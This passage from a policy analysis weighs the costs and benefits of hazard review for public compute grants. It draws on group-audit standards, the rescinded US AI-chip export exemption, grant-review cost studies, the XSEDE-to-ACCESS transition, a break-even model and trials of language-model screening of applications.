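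The projects' risks roughly add up again if success is rare. If each project has a 0.01% chance of success, stopping half of them almost exactly halves the total risk, from 1% to 0.5%. The returns from tax inspections are therefore a better guide to rare, unrelated dangers than to a method that many people are close to achieving.

Reviewing projects after they end would be much less useful for dangerous models than it is for tax. A tax authority can audit someone a year or more later and still recover the money, but once a team has published a dangerous model, nobody can recover the copies.

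### How auditors of corporate groups moved away from size

Auditors of large corporate groups must decide how closely to examine each subsidiary or branch, which they call a component. Under the old version of the international standard, ISA 600, any component that was financially large enough counted as "significant" and normally needed a full audit. The guidance gave 15% of a measure such as group assets or profit as an example threshold. Auditors could also label a component significant because of a specific risk. For the rest, they could often rely on broad comparisons of the figures.

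The revised standard removed this division. ICAEW's *Auditing groups* (2025) calls this one of the most fundamental changes since the standard was created. For financial periods starting on or after 15 December 2023, auditors must apply a risk-based approach to every component, with "no more default scoping based on significance alone". A small subsidiary with unusual transactions may now get more attention than a large one with simple accounts.

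The official reasons for the revision concern audit quality. Tom Seidenstein, who chaired the board that sets the standard, told The Accountant that regulators had identified group audits as needing attention. He expected the revision to make good audits more consistent and the lead auditor more accountable. IFAC's *Basis for Conclusions*, which explains the board's decisions, says the revision was also meant to improve how auditors plan group audits and to clarify how ISA 600 fits with other standards.

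The equivalent for compute would be to ask about every grant's subject, methods and users before deciding how closely to review it. Size would still be one factor, as it is for auditors, because a large component can contain a larger error.

Auditors set a level of materiality, an amount below which errors are unlikely to affect anyone who relies on the accounts, and can judge whether small errors in many components might together exceed it. Hazard reviewers have no equivalent threshold in GPU-hours, because some dangerous fine-tuning takes less than one GPU-hour.

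Replacing a size rule with judgement also makes a programme's decisions harder to check. Anyone can check whether it reviewed every grant above 50,000 GPU-hours, but it takes an expert to check whether it correctly judged a protein-design project to be harmless. A programme without such experts might apply a risk-based rule less well than a simple threshold. It could still review every grant above the threshold and add smaller grants on sensitive subjects, so that misjudging a project's subject would never exempt a large grant from review.

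### The exemption for small orders of AI chips

An export rule that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 explicitly exempted small amounts of compute. The rule would have required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, but not for orders totalling up to roughly 1,700 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, per customer per year. Buyers headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could not use the exemption.

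The government's reason was that the overwhelming majority of orders were this small, and that many came from universities, medical institutions and research organisations with clearly harmless purposes. Those facts show that the exemption would have saved a great deal of paperwork, but they do not show how much of the risk the exempt orders carried. The same caution applies when a compute programme defends its light checks by pointing out that most of its users are students and academics.

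What counts as small also depends on the danger officials have in mind. Running the exemption's 1,700 H100s for a year provides 14.9 million GPU-hours, more than ten times the largest British grant and nearly twice the total on offer in the AI Open Access call. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that is enough to train a model with about twice the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The original Indian grants to Sarvam and BharatGen would still have exceeded the exemption. But the threshold was meant to slow the construction of huge data centres abroad, so a public programme should not use it as a guide for setting its own.

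The exemption's most useful feature for compute grants was that it counted a customer's orders over a whole year, so splitting one order into ten would not have helped. But a smuggler could still have ordered through several companies, and setting up a company is usually easier than recruiting an accomplice at a university.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying it burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries it had placed in a lower tier. Firms were still days away from having to comply with most of the rule, so there was never enough time to see whether buyers would keep their orders just below 1,700 chips.

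A compute programme also has more control after approval than export officials do. Once an exporter has shipped a chip, the buyer can resell it, move it to another country or combine it with others, and officials may find it hard to trace. A compute programme keeps the hardware, so it can correct a mistaken approval if someone notices before the harmful work is finished.

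## What review costs and when it pays

A programme can correct a mistaken approval only if someone spends time checking. Nearly all the evidence on how much time this takes comes from merit review. Hazard review would address different questions, but it would also take scarce time from experts, staff and applicants.

### Canada's minimum request

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada received 702 applications for its 2025 competition, nearly twice as many as in 2016. More than 100 volunteer experts from Canadian institutions scored the science, and staff carried out a separate technical review. In 2024, the Alliance raised the minimum request to its current level, worth about C$22,000 of processor time or C$29,000 of GPU time, to reduce the number of applications.

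The effect was small and brief. Applications fell by 37 in 2024, or 5%, then rose by 32 in 2025, which the Alliance takes as a sign of growing demand. A minimum removes only the requests below it, so a rise in the number of larger projects can quickly offset the reduction.

*The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers for two British research councils took a median of five hours per proposal. If two experts spent that long on each Canadian application, reviewing them all would take about 7,000 hours, or up to 70 per volunteer. At an assumed C$100 an hour, reviewing one application would cost C$1,000, which is 3% to 5% of the value of the smallest eligible request. The processor and GPU time awarded was worth about C$62 million, an average of C$88,000 per application, and review would cost about 1% of that average.

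It makes sense to exempt small requests from merit review, because a useless project can waste only the computing time it receives, and below some size that time is worth less than the review costs. The harm a dangerous project can do isn't limited by the value of its computing time, so the Canadian minimum for merit review doesn't show that smaller projects are safe enough to skip hazard review.

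Adding questions about hazards to the technical review would take less effort. Staff already look for special software requirements and for discrepancies between the online request and the full project description. They also see applications that the scientific reviewers do not, such as fast-track ones.

A programme could save more time by applying its hazard threshold to awards instead of requests. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, applicants usually overestimate their GPU needs, and in 2025 it awarded 31% of the GPU time they requested. Many large requests therefore become much smaller grants.

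### Applicants' time

Reviewers' hours are a small part of the total cost. Pollitt and colleagues surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members in four British funding schemes and estimated that an application cost £24,445 on average, with 89% of that falling on applicants. This was 3% of the amount requested. The success rate was 23%, so there were more than three failed applications for each award, and including their cost raised the figure to 13%. Only 11% of the people contacted responded, and the estimate leaves out the funders' own running costs.

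Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, reached a similar figure for Australia's main medical research scheme. Researchers reported spending an average of 34 working days on each proposal. For the 3,727 proposals submitted in 2012, that came to about 550 working years and AU$66 million in salaries, or 14% of the scheme's budget. Spending longer on a proposal did not improve its chances of being funded.

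Herbert and colleagues could not verify the times, which researchers recalled after submitting. They also left out peer review, administrative help and proposals that people started but never submitted, so they think the true total was higher. But Pollitt and colleagues caution against treating all of an applicant's time as wasted, because some of it goes into planning the research and finding collaborators.

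A 2009 dispute over Canada's main science funder shows how widely such estimates can differ. Two critics of peer review calculated that preparing an application and having it rejected cost C$40,000, more than the average grant of C$30,000. They proposed giving every qualified researcher a grant instead. A reply in the same journal argued that they had overstated the ratio of review costs to grant size by a factor of 26, and that the true cost was less than 5% of the grant.

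Shorter forms save applicants time, but if most applicants fail, the time they spend can still be worth more than the grants awarded. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian scheme for small health grants in which applicants spent about seven days on a proposal and got a decision within eight weeks. The scheme's first round attracted 111 applications and funded six, for AU$275,000 in total. At about AU$520 a day, the salary cost implied by Herbert and colleagues' figures, the applicants' time was worth around AU$390,000, assuming that ineligible applicants spent as long as the others.

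Simplifying a form may not save time overall. Australia's medical funder cut the number of fields in its online form, but the total time applicants spent rose from 574 working years in 2012 to 614 in 2014, according to Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015).

A programme could reduce the cost of hazard review by doing it after the merit decision, so that only successful applicants answer detailed questions. At a success rate of 23%, this would remove more than three-quarters of the reviews. The programme would still need to review some projects whatever the merit decision, because they are dangerous enough that it would want to know about them even if it turned them down.

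The questions should also suit the size of the grant. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed American astronomers and psychologists and found that the average proposal took 116 hours of the lead researcher's time and 55 hours of co-investigators' time. An extra hour on hazards would add little to that, but it could double the work for someone who only needs to submit an abstract to get a small compute grant.

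### Delay

In European programmes, large requests can take longer than small ones. The table combines review times from EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026) and *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). The last column is calculated by adding the longest possible wait for the next cut-off date to the review time.

| Route | Cut-off dates | Time for review | Longest total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
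| Playground, for small firms and new users | none | up to 2 working days | 2 working days |
| Benchmark and Development | monthly | 2 weeks | about 6 weeks |
| AI and data-intensive science | every two months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Regular | twice a year | 4 months | 10 months |
| Extreme scale | twice a year | 6 months | 1 year |

Most of the six-month wait for an extreme-scale project probably comes from finding reviewers, holding meetings and comparing projects, rather than from reading proposals. A specialist could do a 20-hour hazard review in that time without delaying the project. If the same review took a week on the Playground route, it would lengthen the longest wait from two working days to seven. Delay is therefore a stronger objection to full review of small grants than of large ones.

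The two-day Playground assessment covers eligibility and technical feasibility. A short hazard check could fit within that time if few applications needed a closer look.

### The American change from XSEDE to ACCESS

The charter of XSEDE's review board named the programme's costs and the reviewers' time as limits on the process. When ACCESS took over in 2022, it kept board review for the largest requests and simplified the process for the rest. ACCESS (2022) told the centres that run the machines that one aim was to match the effort of writing and reviewing a proposal to the amount of computing time. It also wanted to spare researchers with modest needs from writing a ten-page proposal every year.

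The four types of grant, from smallest to largest, required an abstract, one page, three pages and ten pages, according to Internet2 (2022). ACCESS typically decides on the three smaller types within two weeks. Only the largest, Maximize, goes to a full panel, which meets twice a year, whereas XSEDE's board met four times. White and colleagues found that most of the allocated time still went through that panel in the programme's first 16 months, so ACCESS had removed a lot of paperwork while keeping expert review for most of its compute. In a survey by ACCESS, 83% of respondents were satisfied with the new policies, although people who no longer had to fill in a long form were likely to approve.

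ACCESS (2022) told prospective panel members to expect up to ten requests a round and about six hours of meetings, in return for an honorarium. At five hours per request, the British median, ten requests and the meetings would take 56 hours. Spending another hour per request on hazards would add 18%. But the programme recruits panel members for their knowledge of computational science, and many would not know what to look for in a model trained on viral genomes.

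ACCESS has also tightened its identity checks for grants of every size. Under rules it adopted after NSF issued new guidance in July 2025, project leaders and users must belong to a known organisation and have a matching email address. They must not have links to organisations on several US government lists, including the Entity List used for export controls. If one member's email does not match, the whole project cannot make further requests, including requests for more time.

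Matching an email address to an employer takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to limit this check to large grants. But the check means retired and self-employed researchers can no longer use ACCESS, even if their work is harmless.

For the three smaller grant types, ACCESS releases up to half of the credits at the start and the rest after a progress report of no more than three pages. Officials could check that report for signs that a project had changed direction. This would let them review the project again without delaying its start, but it would come too late to prevent harms that need little compute.

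### The break-even rule

Reviewing a grant for hazards is worthwhile if

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that the project is harmful, d is the chance that the review catches and stops it, H is the harm this avoids, and C is the cost of the review, including delay and the applicant's time.

Suppose a full review takes 20 hours and catches half of harmful projects, while a half-hour check catches a tenth. At an assumed $100 an hour, the full review costs $2,000 and the check costs $50. If stopping a harmful project avoids $10 million of damage, the check pays for itself when more than 1 project in 20,000 is harmful. A full review would catch another 40% of harmful projects for an extra $1,950, so it is worth using instead of the check only when more than about 1 project in 2,000 is harmful.

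H covers only harm that would not have happened anyway. If three out of four people a programme turned away rented GPUs elsewhere and did the same damage, H would be a quarter of the damage. For the biological fine-tuning that took less than one GPU-hour, H would be close to zero, so an expensive review would rarely be worth the money.

The rule also shows where a review threshold should lie. If expected harm is k × s^β for a grant of size s, where k is a constant, full review pays for every grant larger than

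s* = (C / dk)^(1/β)

Halving the hours a review takes halves the best threshold when β is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when β is 0.5. In the lognormal model of XSEDE, a programme that had correctly set its threshold at the top 5% should then review the top 9% if β is 1, or the top 16% if β is 0.5. In the second case, its total review hours would rise, because the number of reviews would triple while each took half as long. If β is 0, full review is worthwhile either for every grant or for none, so no threshold makes sense.

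### The rule applied to XSEDE

The next table applies the same assumed times and detection rates to XSEDE's 13,226 grants over five and a half years. It uses the lognormal model's estimates of how much expected harm would come from the top 5% of grants.

| Policy | Reviewers' hours | Harm prevented if β = 1 | If β = 0.5 | If β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of the top 5% | 13,240 | 36% | 15% | 2.5% |
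| Half-hour check of the other 95% | 6,282 | 3% | 7% | 9.5% |
| Both | 19,522 | 39% | 22% | 12% |
| Full review of every grant | 264,520 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Fully reviewing the top 5% of grants would have taken about one and a half full-time reviewers, based on the 1,650-hour working year that Pollitt and colleagues use. The half-hour checks would have taken less than one additional reviewer, whereas fully reviewing every grant would have taken 29.

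When β is 0.5, an hour of light checks prevents about as much harm as an hour of full review. This result depends heavily on the assumption that light checks catch 10% of harmful projects. If they caught only 2%, they would prevent 1.4% of the harm instead of 7%, and the time would be better spent on lowering the threshold for full review.

At $100 an hour, doing both would have cost about $2 million. With a β of 0.5, this would have been worthwhile if the programme's total expected harm over the period exceeded about $9 million. Replacing the light checks with full reviews would have cost another $24.5 million and prevented a further 28% of the harm, so it would have been worthwhile only if the expected harm exceeded about $88 million.

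Nobody knows which side of these lines a real programme is on, because no compute programme has data that could distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster from a 1 in 100,000 chance. At 1 in 10,000, a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected harm of $100 million, enough to justify full review of every grant. At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $10 million, and only the cheaper combination would be worthwhile.

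The table also includes only reviewers' time. If the 12,564 successful applicants for small grants each spent an hour answering hazard questions, they would spend twice as much time in total as the reviewers. Unsuccessful applications would add more unless the programme asked the questions after the merit decision.

### False alarms

The half-hour check seems quick partly because the table leaves out the time needed to follow up on concerns. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the 12,564 smaller grants is harmful, and a check flags 80% of harmful projects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. That detection rate is far better than the one in the table, but only about 10 of the 638 flagged projects would be harmful. Reviewing each flagged project for 20 hours would take around 12,750 hours, twice as long as the checks themselves and almost as long as reviewing the entire top 5%.

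A lower rate of false alarms helps more than a higher detection rate. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless projects, there would be about 136 concerns, which would take 2,700 hours to follow up. Raising detection from 80% to 100% would catch only two or three more harmful projects, though catching them could still matter a great deal if one would have caused a disaster.

If only 1 in 10,000 projects were harmful, the check with a 5% false alarm rate would flag more than 600 harmless projects for each harmful one. Reviewers who had seen hundreds of false alarms might stop taking flags seriously. A programme should therefore respond to most flags by asking the applicant a question, not by refusing the application. A ten-minute exchange may settle whether a project on "viral spread" concerns disease or social media.

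A full review would make mistakes too. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* analysed Australian panels' scores for proposals in 2009 and found that 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out because of random differences between reviewers. Those panels were judging merit, which experts have long experience of assessing, and they can later see how projects turned out. Hazard reviewers would rarely get such feedback, so their judgements could be at least as inconsistent.

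### Screening with AI

Language models can read applications much faster than people. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses them to find proposals that are unlikely to win funding. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) explains that the lowest-scoring proposals go to two human experts for a quick review. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also consider it weak. The others go on to three detailed expert reviews.

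*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a trial at an undergraduate research programme that had previously relied on a team of graders. A model scored the applications for passion, clarity of purpose and resilience, and had to cite evidence for each score. One coordinator then checked the results and drew up a shortlist in much less time than usual. The model's reliability varied between versions and with the quality of the application.

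Both schemes are meant to identify promising rather than dangerous applicants, so a compute programme could not use their results, however accurate, to estimate the error rate of hazard screening. Agreement with human reviewers is also a weak test of accuracy, because reviewers can disagree widely with each other. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers' scores for 4,000 social science proposals, where 1 would be perfect agreement. There is no good evidence on savings either, since Pollitt and colleagues know of no evaluation of AI in grant review that focuses on costs.

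La Caixa's rule guards against rejecting good proposals, but in hazard screening the more serious mistake is approving a harmful project. Suppose three independent screeners each catch 60% of harmful projects and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If all three had to flag a project before the programme took a closer look, they would catch only 22% of harmful projects, with almost no false alarms. If one flag were enough, they would catch 94% but also flag 14% of harmless projects. Following up those false alarms among XSEDE's smaller grants, at 20 hours each, would take nearly 36,000 hours.

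A model that did all the initial reading would have saved XSEDE the 6,282 hours of half-hour checks. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless projects, people would still have needed about 12,750 hours to follow up on its flags. To bring that below 1,500 hours, the false alarm rate would have to be no more than about 0.5%. Reviewing small grants with AI would therefore take little staff time only if the model raised few false alarms or people could resolve them quickly.

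Applicants who intend misuse could also run drafts through a similar model and rewrite them until it flagged nothing. AI may be more useful for finding links between a new application and past ones, because an applicant cannot change the past ones.

Before relying on a model to screen applications, programmes could measure its error rates on a mix of invented harmful applications and 2,000 real ones from past rounds. A false alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 10 wrong flags among the real applications, compared with about 100 at a rate of 5%, so the two rates would be easy to distinguish. The detection rate would be harder to measure, because the invented applications might be easier to spot than those from someone trying to hide a harmful purpose.
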